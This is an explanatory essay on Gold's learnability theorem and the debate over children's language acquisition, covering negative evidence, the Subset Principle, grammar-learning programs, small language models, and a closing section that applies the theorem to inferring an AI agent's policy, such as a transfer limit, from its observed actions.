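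A reformulation partly avoids the problem Marcus described. Because the adult offers a different form for the same meaning, the child can locate the error without averaging over dozens of replies. Scholz correctly objects that Gold's positive theorem requires an informant who eventually labels every string, which no parent does, but a learner may need far fewer labels. If a child's grammar is too large, the child will probably say some of the extra sentences, and these are the ones for which the child most needs a negative label.

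It is less clear whether all children receive such replies. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, cites Elinor Ochs and Bambi Schieffelin's work on Kaluli families in Papua New Guinea, who do not treat infants as conversation partners, and on Samoan families, who rarely talk with them at length. Children in both communities learn to speak without any known delay. This suggests that reformulation in infancy is not essential, though Chouinard and Clark's evidence comes from children old enough to reply. Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), describing Gold's motivation in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, acknowledge that the claim that children learn from positive examples alone is now disputed.

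### Learning from failed predictions

Prinz proposed that children could learn a language without correction. A child who predicts what adults will say next, but never hears a certain kind of predicted sentence, can conclude that the rule behind the prediction was wrong. Johnson replied that Gold's theorem already covers such learners, since a strategy based on missing sentences is still a function from examples to guesses.

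Scholz adds that a sentence's absence from the input is usually not evidence that it is ungrammatical. A child who has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause would be wrong to conclude that English forbids the combination. Any finite sample lacks countless grammatical sentences, and a learner that treated each absence as a prohibition would keep guessing wrong grammars forever.

These replies show that missing sentences cannot replace an informant if the text can be in any order, but children might still be able to use them. The results on random examples showed that a learner that knows roughly how often certain sentences should appear can identify even a superfinite class with probability one. Such a learner can ignore the absence of sentences containing both "wombat" and "soliloquy", which would be rare in any case, and still infer from the absence of "he am" that it is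 ungrammatical. Prinz's proposal is best understood as a form of Gold's third suggestion, that children do not face arbitrary texts.

The order of the sentences could help in a similar way. Pinker describes a result by Jerome Feldman in which the learner can calculate, for any length, a time by which every grammatical sentence up to that length will have appeared. After that time, the learner can infer that any missing string up to that length is ungrammatical. Adults do use longer sentences as children grow, but a child never reaches a point of having heard all the short ones. Pinker also reports that attempts to find a useful progression from grammatically simple to complex sentences in parents' speech had been disappointing.

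### Grammars designed to be learnable

Some linguists responded to the theorem by looking for a class of grammars that children could learn. Pinker warns that restricting the class is not enough by itself. The class must be large enough to include every language a child might meet, but the examples must eventually rule out all but one of its grammars.

Kenneth Wexler and Peter Culicover, building on work with Henry Hamburger, gave a detailed proof of this kind in *Formal Principles of Language Acquisition* (1980). They used transformational grammars, which first build a "deep structure" for a sentence and then rearrange it by rules called transformations. Their learner receives each sentence together with its deep structure, on the assumption that a child can work out the structure from the meaning and the situation. It proceeds as follows:

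1. Apply the current transformations to the deep structure, and compare the result with the sentence heard.
2. If they match, change nothing.
3. If they differ, choose at random between discarding one of the transformations just used and adding a new one that would give the right sentence.

The learner does not store examples after processing them. A wrong grammar may produce errors only on sentences with many nested clauses, which a child might never hear. Wexler and Culicover therefore restricted what transformations can do. Two of their restrictions are the Binary Principle, which lets a transformation reach no further than from one clause into the next, and the Freezing Principle, which prevents transformations from altering the inside of a phrase after an earlier transformation has given it an unusual structure.

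They proved that, under these and some further restrictions, any wrong grammar makes an error on some sentence with at most two levels of embedded clauses. Such sentences keep appearing, and each time one exposes an error, the learner has some chance of making the right repair. With probability one, the learner eventually reaches a correct grammar.

The proof also depends heavily on the deep structures. If each deep structure corresponds to a single sentence, then hearing that sentence shows that any other sentence the learner would have produced from it is wrong, so every example provides negative evidence. A text in Gold's sense contains only the sentences, so the proof does not show that the restrictions on transformations would be enough without help from meaning.

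### A finite number of switches

In the 1980s, Chomsky and others adopted a more radical restriction. Under the "principles and parameters" approach, all human languages share a fixed set of principles and differ only in the values of a limited number of parameters. Dupre's example is a parameter for whether the main word of a phrase comes before or after the words that complete it. English puts the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after, so in theory a child could set this parameter after hearing a few simple sentences.

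With 30 parameters of two values each, there are about a billion possible languages. Any finite class of languages is identifiable from text, so this approach escapes Gold's theorem because the number of languages is finite. Scholz suggests instead that it escapes because a child who sets parameters is not testing hypotheses, but such a child is still a learner in Gold's sense, since what the child hears determines which language it settles on.

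Finiteness alone does not make learning feasible. Flammarion and colleagues study the regular languages recognized by automata with at most s states. For any fixed s and alphabet, this class is finite and therefore identifiable, but they prove that the memory a learner needs grows exponentially with s. With memory that grows only polynomially, a learner can still settle on a subset of the target language that is missing only strings of at most 2s − 2 symbols (18 symbols for ten states). This weakens the comparison with children, because the short sentences the learner may miss are the ones people use most.

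### The Subset Principle

Even if the number of possible languages is finite, a child can get stuck by trying them in the wrong order. Robert Berwick, and later Wexler and Rita Manzini, proposed that children follow the Subset Principle, choosing the parameter value that gives the smallest language consistent with what they have heard.

Reflexive pronouns provide an example. In "John thinks that Bill likes himself", the English word "himself" can only mean Bill, while the Japanese word *zibun* in the corresponding sentence can mean either man. If we pair each sentence with its meaning, the English setting allows a subset of the pairs that the Japanese setting allows. A child learning English who began with the Japanese setting would never hear anything to contradict it. A child who begins with the English setting can reach the right setting for either language, because Japanese speakers will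 sooner or later use *zibun* in a way that the English setting rules out.

Dupre describes a test of the same idea applied to meaning. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" normally means that Ted ordered neither. The corresponding sentence in Mandarin means that Ted skipped at least one of the two. The English reading is true in fewer situations, so a cautious child should start with it, even when learning Mandarin. Studies of children learning Mandarin, Japanese, Russian and Turkish found that they do begin with the narrower reading. The adults around them use the wider one, so the children are unlikely to have learned the narrower reading from them.

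However, children in experiments on a related Korean construction did not consistently choose the narrower reading. The construction combines negation with a quantifier, and children get little evidence about which reading is correct. Each child seemed to settle on one at random. So the evidence supports the Subset Principle in some constructions but not as a general law of how children learn.

The principle also cannot make a superfinite class learnable. Scholz describes an imaginary learner, Cautious Connie, who guesses a finite language whenever one fits the examples and so never settles on an infinite target.

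### From constrained to innate

Even if children succeed only because their learning is constrained in some way, it does not follow that the constraint is innate. Johnson points out that Gold's model contains no notion of innateness. A learner in the model is a function, and the theorem applies whether that function comes from genes, earlier experience or an engineer.

It isn't clear what an unconstrained learner would be. Gold's theorem shows only that a child who could guess any language would fail to learn at least one of them. In the usual argument, this child counts as unconstrained and so must fail, but the child would still learn to speak normally if nobody spoke the languages on which it failed. Pinker makes a similar point about children who rule out such languages from the start, writing that it would not be surprising if they could not learn "various gerrymandered or exotic languages".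 Every possible learner, including the general-purpose learners that empiricists favour, is constrained in the sense that there are some languages it can't learn.

Hardly anyone believes that a creature with no inborn abilities could learn to talk, so the dispute is over what kind of constraint children have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* distinguishes general nativists, who think that children need only general inborn abilities, from linguistic nativists, who think that some of what is inborn is specific to language. Gold's theorem cannot settle the matter because it applies to sets of any items. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used very similar reasoning in 1963 to show that any machine for finding regularities in its experience will miss some of them. If such proofs established inborn knowledge of grammar, they would also establish inborn knowledge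 of every other subject in which people generalize from examples.

A constraint that helps with language may have a wider use. Dupre discusses the assumption that each kind of object has only one name, which looks like a rule for learning words. Young children who see a dog and an unfamiliar animal, and are asked for "the lemur", pick the unfamiliar one because they already have a word for dogs. A border collie called Rico, trained to fetch objects by name, made the same inference, though nobody supposes that dogs have an inborn faculty of language.

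The restriction might also come from the history of languages. Deacon, and later Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, argued that languages change over generations to suit the people who learn them, so that the ones that are hard to learn die out. The class of human languages would then be small because of how people learn in general, and children would need no advance knowledge of it. Dupre replies with the example of deaf children in Nicaragua, who developed a new sign language with the characteristic features of other human languages, though the signing around the first learners lacked them. The language had no long history in which to adapt. This is good evidence for some inborn contribution, but by itself it doesn't show that the contribution is specific to language.

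Linguistic nativists have their own reason to keep the inborn part small, because they have to explain how it evolved. It is hard to see why natural selection would have produced a parameter for the position of the verb. Dupre describes this as one reason why Chomsky and others replaced the principles and parameters approach with the Minimalist Program in the 1990s. In that theory, the only strictly necessary operation of grammar is one that combines two expressions into a larger one.

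### Identifiable or acquirable

Johnson's main objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold's sense, which Johnson calls identifiable, requires a learner to succeed on every text, with no deadline. When people observe that children learn languages, they mean what Johnson calls acquirable. A class of languages is acquirable if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, comes to speak the local language, or something close enough to it, between about the ages of one and five.

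Neither identifiability nor acquirability implies the other. Acquirability requires that a child be able to do the learning, and in a realistic amount of time. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after about 4,280,000 sentences, or about 2,900 a day over four years. An identifiable class may take far more time to learn than anyone has. Pinker calculates that a learner that tries out finite-state grammars one by one would have to test more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them, even if the grammars used only seven words and seven internal states. But acquirability is less strict about the input and the result, since it allows a child to fail on bizarre sequences of sentences and to end up with a grammar slightly different from its parents'.

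If "learnable" means acquirable, natural languages are certainly learnable, but Gold's theorem gives no reason to think they would be unlearnable without constraints or negative data. If it means identifiable in the limit, the theorem does support the claim that they would be unlearnable without such help, but nobody has shown that natural languages are learnable in this sense. Children's success in ordinary homes is no evidence that they would succeed with the teacher in Gold's proof, who holds back new sentences until the learner settles on a guess. Either reading leaves one premise unsupported, and mixing the two makes the argument invalid.

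This diagnosis is correct. Johnson goes further, though, and compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which proves that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. Real calculators work well because the truths they cannot compute do not come up in practice. Johnson thinks the texts on which children would fail are similarly remote from normal life.

That comparison is weaker, because a text does not have to be bizarre to mislead a learner. If longer sentences are rare enough, even a large random sample from an infinite language will look as if it came from a finite one. A defender of the argument could replace the malicious teacher with random examples, and the negative theorem would still hold if the learner knows nothing about their distribution.

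Such a defender cannot keep the theorem while allowing children to be approximately right, or to rely on known regularities in what adults say. Either change would make some unidentifiable classes learnable, and both are plausible for children. Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner needs no specific knowledge of language, but it is uncomputable, and their theorem does not guarantee that four million sentences would be enough for it to learn any particular rule. So neither Gold's theorem nor these positive results show whether a general-purpose learner would succeed where children do.

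### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists have a separate argument for innate knowledge, which people often confuse with Gold's theorem. Chomsky was already arguing in 1965 that children approach language with strong expectations about its form. In the version now called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, linguists start with a particular fact that adult speakers know and argue that children could not have learned it from the speech they hear using only general methods of learning.

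Chomsky's best-known example concerns questions. To turn "The man is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child might infer either of two rules from this:

- Move the first "is" in the sentence.
- Move the "is" that belongs to the main clause.

The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". The first rule produces "Is the man who tall is in the room?", and the second produces the correct "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Chomsky claims that children never make the mistake, although a person may live for years without hearing a sentence that would rule out the first rule. He concludes that children assume from the start that grammatical rules depend on the structure of a sentence and not on the order of its words.

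Gold's theorem is irrelevant to this example. Neither rule gives a language that contains the other, so one correct question of the longer kind is enough to decide between them. A text includes every sentence of the language, so a learner in Gold's model eventually receives such a question. Chomsky's argument depends on these questions being too rare in real life, whereas Gold's theorem shows that some classes are unidentifiable even when the learner receives every positive example.

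Other examples come closer to Gold's concerns. English speakers can ask "What will Selim sell?", but they cannot turn "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell and his bike?" A child who thought this question was allowed would have a language that properly contained English in this respect, and no positive example would correct the error. Linguists call this general difficulty the "logical problem of language acquisition". Johnson stresses that this case also differs from the theorem. With only two candidates, a learner can start with the smaller language and switch to the larger one if somebody asks the forbidden question. The theorem applies only when no strategy, including this kind of ordering, works for the whole class of languages.

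The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is therefore a series of empirical claims, one for each fact about grammar. Each depends on how often the relevant sentences occur and on what a general-purpose learner could infer from other sentences. Dupre notes that critics dispute Chomsky's claim that children rarely hear the decisive questions. Even if they rarely do, a learner might be able to choose the right rule from other evidence, such as the way English treats "the man who is tall" as a unit in sentences that are not questions.

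## What grammar-learning programs and language models show

Researchers have built programs that learn quite rich grammars from positive examples alone. None contradicts Gold's theorem, because each either considers a restricted range of grammars or gets its examples from a well-behaved source. Most are also judged by an easier test than identification in the limit. But several have learned things from such data that linguists had said no general-purpose learner could, so they matter to the argument about how children learn language.

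### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". An artificial grammar generated the sentences, and verbs had to agree with their subjects even when relative clauses came between them. The network received each word as an arbitrary code that carried no information about the word's meaning or part of speech. With each word, it also received its own previous internal state, which gave it some memory of the sentence.

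The network failed when it received the full mixture of sentences from the start. It made errors even on the training sentences, sometimes getting agreement right across a long clause but wrong between neighbouring words. Elman then trained it in five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share with relative clauses rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase until it reached 100 percent. After this training the network succeeded, even on new sentences. It scored 0.852 on a measure of how closely its predictions matched the actual probabilities of the next word, where 1 is perfect.

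Elman also tried keeping the full mixture and restricting the network's memory. The program erased the network's internal state after every three or four words at first, then at longer and longer intervals. This worked too, and Elman suggested that young children's limited memory may help them learn a language.

Gold's theorem does not predict the first failure, because it concerns classes of languages and this network was trained on a single language. Elman nevertheless describes the failure as just what Gold might have predicted, and also misreports the theorem by stating that regular languages can be learned from positive examples.

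Later experiments did not confirm the need for a simple start. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997) that such networks could learn without one, and that delaying the complex sentences often made learning harder. Their *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999) argued that Gold's result does not apply if the sentences come from a random source. This needs a qualification, since random examples alone do not make more classes of languages identifiable. But a network that predicts words does not have to identify a language. Training slightly lowers the probability it gave to any word that did not come next, so a word that never occurs in a certain position gradually becomes improbable there.

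### Learning by substitution

Elman's experiments did not prove that the network would learn any particular class of languages. *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages* (Clark and Eyraud, 2007) gave such a proof for a program based on the linguist Zellig Harris's idea that two phrases are of the same kind if they occur in the same surroundings. To apply this idea, a learner needs to know whether two phrases share all of their surroundings, but it can observe only that they share some.

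Clark and Eyraud removed this difficulty by considering only languages in which sharing one context is enough. A language L is substitutable if, for any strings u and v, whenever

lur and lvr both belong to L for some l and r,

then, for every l′ and r′,

l′ur′ belongs to L exactly when l′vr′ does.

Here l and r are whatever stands to the left and right, and either may be empty.

Suppose each string in the target language has any number of *a*s, then one *c*, then equally many *b*s, and the learner has seen only *c* and *acb*. Both are complete strings of the language, so they share the empty context and must be interchangeable everywhere. Replacing the *c* inside *acb* with *acb* gives *aacbb*. Repeating the replacement gives *aaacbbb* and then every longer string, so two examples are enough to derive the whole infinite language.

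The program never overgeneralizes on a substitutable language, because any substitutable language that contains the examples must also contain every string the program derives. The target is therefore the smallest substitutable language that contains *c* and *acb*, and these two strings are a tell-tale set for it. In general, the program can learn from a well-chosen set of examples no larger than the number of rules in the target grammar, and it runs in time polynomial in the total length of the sample.

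The class avoids Gold's theorem by leaving out many finite languages, including the one that contains only *a* and *aa*. Both strings share the empty context, so the program would treat them as interchangeable and guess all strings of *a*s. The class also leaves out some very simple infinite languages. For example, the language is no longer substitutable if the *c* in the middle is removed, so that equally many *b*s directly follow the *a*s.

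Clark and Eyraud tried the program on Chomsky's example of forming questions. They gave it six short sentences. One was the question "is the man hungry?", and the other five were statements, including "the man died", "the man who is hungry died", "the man is hungry" and "the man is ordering dinner".

The resulting grammar generates "is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" but not the incorrect "is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" The program treats "the man" and "the man who is hungry" as interchangeable because both come before "died". It also treats "hungry" and "ordering dinner" as interchangeable because both follow "the man is". Making both replacements in "is the man hungry?" gives the correct question.

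Clark and Eyraud call this a refutation of an argument for innate knowledge of grammar. It does refute the assumption that a learner must hear a question of exactly this type to get the rule right, but it doesn't show that the program could learn English, which is not substitutable. "Hungry" and "ordering dinner" can both follow "the man is", but only "hungry" can go between "the" and "man". Clark and Eyraud acknowledge that with more realistic data the program would eventually accept the incorrect questions too.

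### Choosing a kind of grammar from speech to a child

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, tested whether a learner could discover from real speech that sentences are built from phrases inside phrases. They used the sentences that adults said to Adam, one of the children in Brown and Hanlon's study of correction. They removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complicated types, which left 21,671 utterances. They then replaced each word with its part of speech, which reduced the utterances to 2,336 different sentence patterns.

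The candidates included a list of all the patterns and a grammar that allows any sequence of words. Between these extremes were several regular grammars, which build a sentence in one direction, and two context-free grammars, which can use a phrase such as "the man who is tall" as a unit anywhere in a sentence. Perfors and colleagues favored no kind of grammar in advance and scored each one much as Horning did, weighing its simplicity against its fit to the data.

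The following table gives the natural logarithms of the scores for the best grammars a limited search found. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| How the learner counts sentences | Best regular grammar | Best context-free grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Each pattern once | −27,311 | −27,000 |
| Every utterance separately | −135,704 | −145,729 |
| Some utterances count as repeats from memory | −133,958 | −133,659 |

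In the first row, the difference of 311 makes the context-free grammar more than 10¹³⁵ times as probable as the regular grammar. The context-free grammar fits many patterns with few rules, because the rules for a phrase work wherever the phrase appears. But when every utterance counts separately, there is almost ten times as much data with no more variety, so a close fit matters more than simplicity and the regular grammar is more probable. The third row is based on the assumption that people sometimes repeat a stored sentence instead of constructing a new one, and there the context-free grammar is again more probable. The result therefore depends on a plausible assumption about how people produce sentences.

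Which grammar scores best also depends on how much the learner has heard. The memorized list scored best for the eight most common patterns, and the context-free grammars overtook it only when the corpus included rarer ones. Even so, the first hour of recordings, made when Adam was two years and three months old, was enough to favour the context-free grammars.

Adults told Adam that "eagles that are alive can fly", but the corpus contains no question of the form "can eagles that are alive fly?" The context-free grammars still accept this question and reject "are eagles that alive can fly?", while the regular grammars reject both.

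This is evidence against the claim that children must know in advance that grammar depends on phrases. It has little to do with Gold's theorem, because the learner chose from a short list of grammars, and any finite class of languages is identifiable. Perfors and colleagues designed most of the grammars by hand, assumed that the child can already sort words into parts of speech, and did not try to model how a child might search for the best grammar.

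### Searching through programs

In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) allowed a far larger range of hypotheses. Their learner considers every program it can build from a short list of operations, such as joining two strings, removing the first character, tossing a coin and calling another function. These operations can express any computation, so the hypotheses include a superfinite class. The learner scores programs much as Horning scored grammars, favoring shorter ones.

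Yang and Piantadosi tested the learner on 56 simple formal languages and on languages from psychology experiments, using samples of 1 to 100,000 random strings. For most of the languages it learned, it needed surprisingly few strings, often fewer than ten. One language consists of strings with equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s in that order, which no context-free grammar can describe. The learner scored nearly perfectly on it after about 10 strings, while a learner that only memorized its examples needed about 100,000. A small English-like grammar took a few hundred strings.

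The learner learned the set of all strings of *a*s more easily than the set of just *a*, *aa* and *aaa*, because the program for the infinite language is shorter. It therefore tends to start with a guess that is too large, violating the Subset Principle. It can abandon that guess because the strings are random, so the absence of longer ones is evidence against the infinite language. By Gold's theorem, a teacher who could choose the strings could still make this learner fail.

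Some languages were too hard for the program. It had difficulty with strings that contain equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s in any order, because its operations cannot express that rule briefly. Yang and Piantadosi argue more generally that only a few languages can have short descriptions, so even a learner that could in principle represent every language will find almost all of them hard. Therefore, the fact that children never learn certain patterns does not by itself show that their minds contain a rule against those patterns.

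Kodner, Caplan and Yang, in *Another model not for the learning of language*, objected to how Yang and Piantadosi tested their program-learning model. For most languages, Yang and Piantadosi compared only the program's 25 most probable strings with the 25 most frequent strings in the same data used for training. Kodner and colleagues showed that a very simple model, which looks only at sequences of three symbols, also scores well on several of the languages. They added that the program-learning model failed on a fragment of English with only 35 sentences, even after seven days of computing.

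Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al*, answered that Kodner and colleagues had tried the simple model only on finite-state languages, which it can represent, and that it fails the same test on more complex ones. This is a good answer to the complaint about the simple model, but it does not make the test evidence of identification, because a program that generated only the right 25 strings would get a perfect score on an infinite language. Yang and Piantadosi also found that the best programs for the English-like grammar agreed on common strings and differed on rare ones, and they concluded that recovering a parent's exact grammar must be difficult.

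### Language models with a child's amount of text

A language model is a much larger network that learns through Elman's task of predicting what comes next. Developers usually train it on trillions of words, far more than any child hears. To make a chatbot, they then train it further using human judgments of its answers, which are a form of negative evidence.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, removes most of the advantage in data that language models have over children. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track, and try to do well on tests of syntax. A child needs an estimated 4.3 million or so sentences, which is about 21 million words at an average of five words per sentence and falls between the two limits. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes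 Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the fourth round, kept both limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Earlier rounds had supplied only English data.

The amount of text is more realistic than its content. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39 percent of the first round's text was of a kind a child might plausibly encounter, and that the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. At least in the two main tracks, the models are also given only text, without the objects and events it describes.

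A small training set also makes a model's success harder to interpret. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that, with so little input, the model's inductive bias largely determines what it learns. This bias includes the network's architecture, its initial settings and the method that adjusts them during training. If such a model masters a rule of syntax, its bias is part of the explanation, and nobody has shown that children's brains have a similar bias. A model trained on trillions of words depends less on its bias, but training on so much input makes it less like a child.

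### Languages that people could not learn

Another way to study a model's bias is to train it on languages that no human community could speak. Chomsky and others had argued that language models reveal nothing about human language because they would learn such languages as easily as real ones. Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by altering an English corpus. Some of their languages shuffle the words of each sentence, while others require counting, with the marker for a singular or plural verb placed four words after the verb. They trained several copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on each language. The models learned English more efficiently than the altered versions.

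Critics dispute what this shows. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reviews several such experiments and finds that models often learn impossible languages just as well as real ones, though they have difficulty with randomly shuffled languages. That difficulty is weak evidence of a human-like bias, since shuffling destroys the patterns that any learner would use to predict the next word.

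*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) notes that linguists also have no solid theory of which languages are impossible, and calls the ranking of languages that Kallini and colleagues used arbitrary. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) counts a language as impossible only if it would violate an inborn bias specific to language. No version of English exists in which people say every sentence four times, but we don't need grammar to explain why. Other patterns may be rare because they are hard to learn by general methods or awkward for communication. The paper argues that language models fail to separate possible from impossible languages under this stricter definition.

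Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, defend the method partly because the alternatives are limited. Researchers can't ethically raise a child on an impossible language, and adults in experiments bring the habits of their own language. They agree that the most informative comparisons are between real languages and impossible ones that differ from them only slightly. The experiments so far support only the conclusion that some languages are harder for these networks to learn than others, and that these differences partly match what linguists expect of people.

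Gold's theorem concerns which classes of languages a learner can identify, not how quickly it learns each one, so it does not show which side is right. A network that learned English and an altered version of English equally fast would be consistent with the theorem, since any class of two languages is identifiable.

### Why no trained model refutes the theorem

To refute Gold's theorem, a model would have to identify a superfinite class of languages from text, which the proof rules out for every learner, including neural networks. An architecture that masters English, Dutch and Chinese has succeeded on three languages, which is consistent with the theorem because any finite class of languages is identifiable from text.

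A network's finite size imposes a similar limit. A network with a fixed number of parameters, each stored in a fixed number of bits, has only finitely many possible settings. If a fixed rule determines which language each setting represents, the network can guess only finitely many languages, however much text it sees.

A language model does not come with a rule for deciding which strings are grammatical. It assigns probabilities to strings, and a grammatical sentence can be less probable than an ungrammatical one if it is longer or uses rarer words. Tests of syntax avoid this problem by comparing pairs of similar sentences, but any finite set of pairs leaves infinitely many sentences untested. The fluent text that models produce is evidence that they can generate a language, which does not require identifying it.

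Gold's theorem also does not predict that language models should fail. Nobody arranges their training text to mislead them, and developers are satisfied if the models predict that text well.

### Which claims about children are under pressure

These results can be read as showing that general learners are enough. Piantadosi emphasizes that large language models produce sentences with several embedded clauses and make few agreement errors, abilities that have each been the subject of many linguistics dissertations. The results can also be read as showing that the models succeed because their architecture and training method supply the constraint the theorem requires. These readings are compatible. Every learner described here has some constraint, such as the assumption of substitutability, a preference for short programs or the design of a network, and at least the preference for short programs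 is clearly not specific to language.

Yang and Piantadosi argue that a learner which considers every possible program can have less built into it than one that considers a few grammars. They compare the hypotheses to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, which can be described in a few words even though describing a typical book in it takes a whole book. An unrestricted range of hypotheses could therefore need less innate information than a single detailed grammar. This is a sound point about the size of the description, but such a learner also needs a practical way to search, and theirs took days to handle quite small languages.

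Among claims about children, the most vulnerable are claims that something cannot be learned. Yang and Piantadosi quote a linguistics textbook's claim that, given certain assumptions, infinite systems of rules are in principle "both unlearnable and unacquirable". Their program acquires such systems, at least approximately, from a few strings. The programs of Clark and Eyraud and of Perfors and colleagues undermine the claim that, without hearing the decisive questions, children could get Chomsky's question rule right only if they knew in advance that rules depend on structure. Large language models cast doubt on the broader premise that no general-purpose algorithm could learn a natural language from positive examples. That premise is much easier to defend if it is limited to learning from the amount and kind of speech that a child hears.

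None of this shows that children learn as these programs do. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* gives the example of the English past tense, where children first say "broke", then "breaked", and later "broke" again. Two learners can end with the same grammar after making different mistakes, so a test of the finished model cannot show whether it learned the past tense as a child does.

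## Inferring a system's policy from what it is seen to do

Gold's and Angluin's theorems apply to sets of any items a learner can tell apart, including actions. Suppose an observer watches a payment program, a robot or an AI model to work out its policy, the rule that determines what it does, or may do, in each situation. Policies then take the place of languages, and recorded actions take the place of sentences. The observer avoids the problem of overgeneralization if the record shows how the system responds to every situation, but may not if it shows only things the system was allowed to do.

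Only part of this translation comes from the literature. Shafer explains how to treat a function as a language, and Papazov and Flammarion study learners that observe a machine as it runs. Gold and Angluin did not discuss permissions or spending limits, so conclusions about those are applications of their theorems, not results they published.

### A complete table of situations and actions

Suppose first that the policy is deterministic, meaning that the system always takes the same action in the same situation. Shafer notes that identification in the limit also covers the learning of functions if each example is a pair made up of an input and its output. For a policy π, the target language is then the complete table

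G(π) = {(s, π(s)) : s is a situation}.

The policy of a program that sends each incoming message to billing, sales or support can be written as a table with one entry for every possible message. A text for the policy eventually presents every entry.

A policy's table G(π) pairs each situation s with a single action π(s), so no table can properly contain another that covers the same situations. If G(ρ) contains G(π), it includes the pair (s, π(s)) for every situation s. Since G(ρ) has only one entry for each s, ρ(s) = π(s), and the two policies are identical. A learner therefore cannot overgeneralize. Every positive example also works as a negative one, because a program that sends a certain message to billing does not send it to sales. If there are only two possible actions, such as accepting and rejecting, the pairs are exactly the labelled examples that an informant gives.

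As with an informant, an unrestricted learner can therefore identify any countable class of deterministic policies by enumeration. The class must be countable because a learner can make only countably many different guesses. If there are infinitely many situations and at least two actions, the class of all policies is uncountable, so no learner can identify it.

Gold proved that no algorithm can identify all the total computable functions, meaning those computed by some program that halts on every input. Like the argument about recursive languages and informants, the proof forces the learner to keep changing its guess forever. In practice, a candidate program may run for an hour on an observed input without producing an answer. The learner cannot determine whether to reject the program, because it may be slow or it may never answer.

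### Information about time and visible work

Papazov and Flammarion overcome this difficulty with information about running time. In the simplest case, the learner knows the general form of a time limit. For example, it may know that, for some unknown constant c, the target program takes at most c × nᶜ steps on an input of length n. The learner has a list of all Turing machines and proceeds as follows:

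1. Start with C = 1.
2. Run the first C machines on every observed input of length n for at most C × nᶜ steps, with c set to C.
3. If any of these machines gives all the right outputs in time, guess the first that does. Otherwise, increase C by one and go back to step 2.

A machine that takes too long now counts as wrong, so the learner never waits forever. A correct machine passes once C is at least as large as both its position on the list and its constant. Every wrong machine fails on some input that eventually appears, so the learner settles on a correct one. The method works for all functions computable in polynomial time, and for those computable in exponential time if the time limit is exponential.

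The learner does not need a general limit if each example comes with a rough upper bound on how long the computation took. Papazov and Flammarion imagine a robot at a terminal, timing each reply with its clock. With such bounds, the learner can identify every function that a Turing machine can compute, even functions with no answer for some inputs. Papazov and Flammarion extend the theorem to any physical computer by assuming that a Turing machine can simulate the computer with a limited slowdown. Both methods are far too slow for practical use because the number of Turing machines with n states grows faster than exponentially in n.

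The learner may also watch the work being done. When a teacher solves an equation on a blackboard, a student sees what the teacher writes and where the chalk is, but not what happens in the teacher's brain. Papazov and Flammarion call such a record a policy trajectory. For a Turing machine, each step of the trajectory shows the symbol the machine reads, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves, but not its internal state. The learner can treat the symbols read as the input to a finite-state machine, and the writing and movement as its output. It therefore only has to identify a finite-state machine, which it can do by enumeration.

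However, even with a full record of visible behavior, an observer cannot tell how long they need to watch. Papazov and Flammarion prove this with pairs of machines built from any program T and an input to T. Given a string x, both machines run T on that input for as many steps as x has symbols. If T halts in that time, one machine outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Otherwise, both stop after the same visible steps.

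If T halts after a billion steps, the two machines give the same answer on every string shorter than a billion symbols and different answers on all longer ones. If T runs forever, they never differ. If a program could compute from the machines' descriptions how long the strings must be to tell them apart, anyone could decide whether T halts by trying every string up to that length. Since no program can decide this in general, no program can compute the length either. Both machines run in time proportional to the length of their input, so the result holds even if the observer knows that the system is fast.

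The theorem concerns the length of the examples, not their number. A single long string is enough to distinguish the two machines if T halts. Papazov and Flammarion leave open whether an efficient learner could learn from a few examples, some of them very long.

### An agent with a transfer limit

A record of permitted actions raises the problem of overgeneralization again. Consider an AI agent that makes payments from a company's account. Its policy allows transfers of any whole number of dollars, either up to some limit n or with no limit. An auditor sees only the transfers that go through. The sets of permitted amounts are

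Pₙ = {1, 2, …, n} for each limit n, and P∞ = {1, 2, 3, …}.

Suppose that every permitted amount eventually appears in the record, as in a text. An auditor who knows that the agent has some limit can identify it by always guessing the largest transfer so far. After transfers of $40, $15, $200 and $75, the guesses are $40, $40, $200 and $200. If the limit is $500, a transfer of $500 eventually appears, and the guess is right from then on.

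Adding "no limit" to the candidates makes the class unidentifiable. The sets form a growing chain whose union is P∞, just like the languages made up of strings of *a*s, so the waiting teacher's strategy defeats the auditor. The transfers stay at or below $200 until the auditor settles on that limit, then one of $201 appears, and the same thing happens at each new limit the auditor settles on. The agent need not be trying to mislead anyone, because the theorem only requires that such a sequence is possible.

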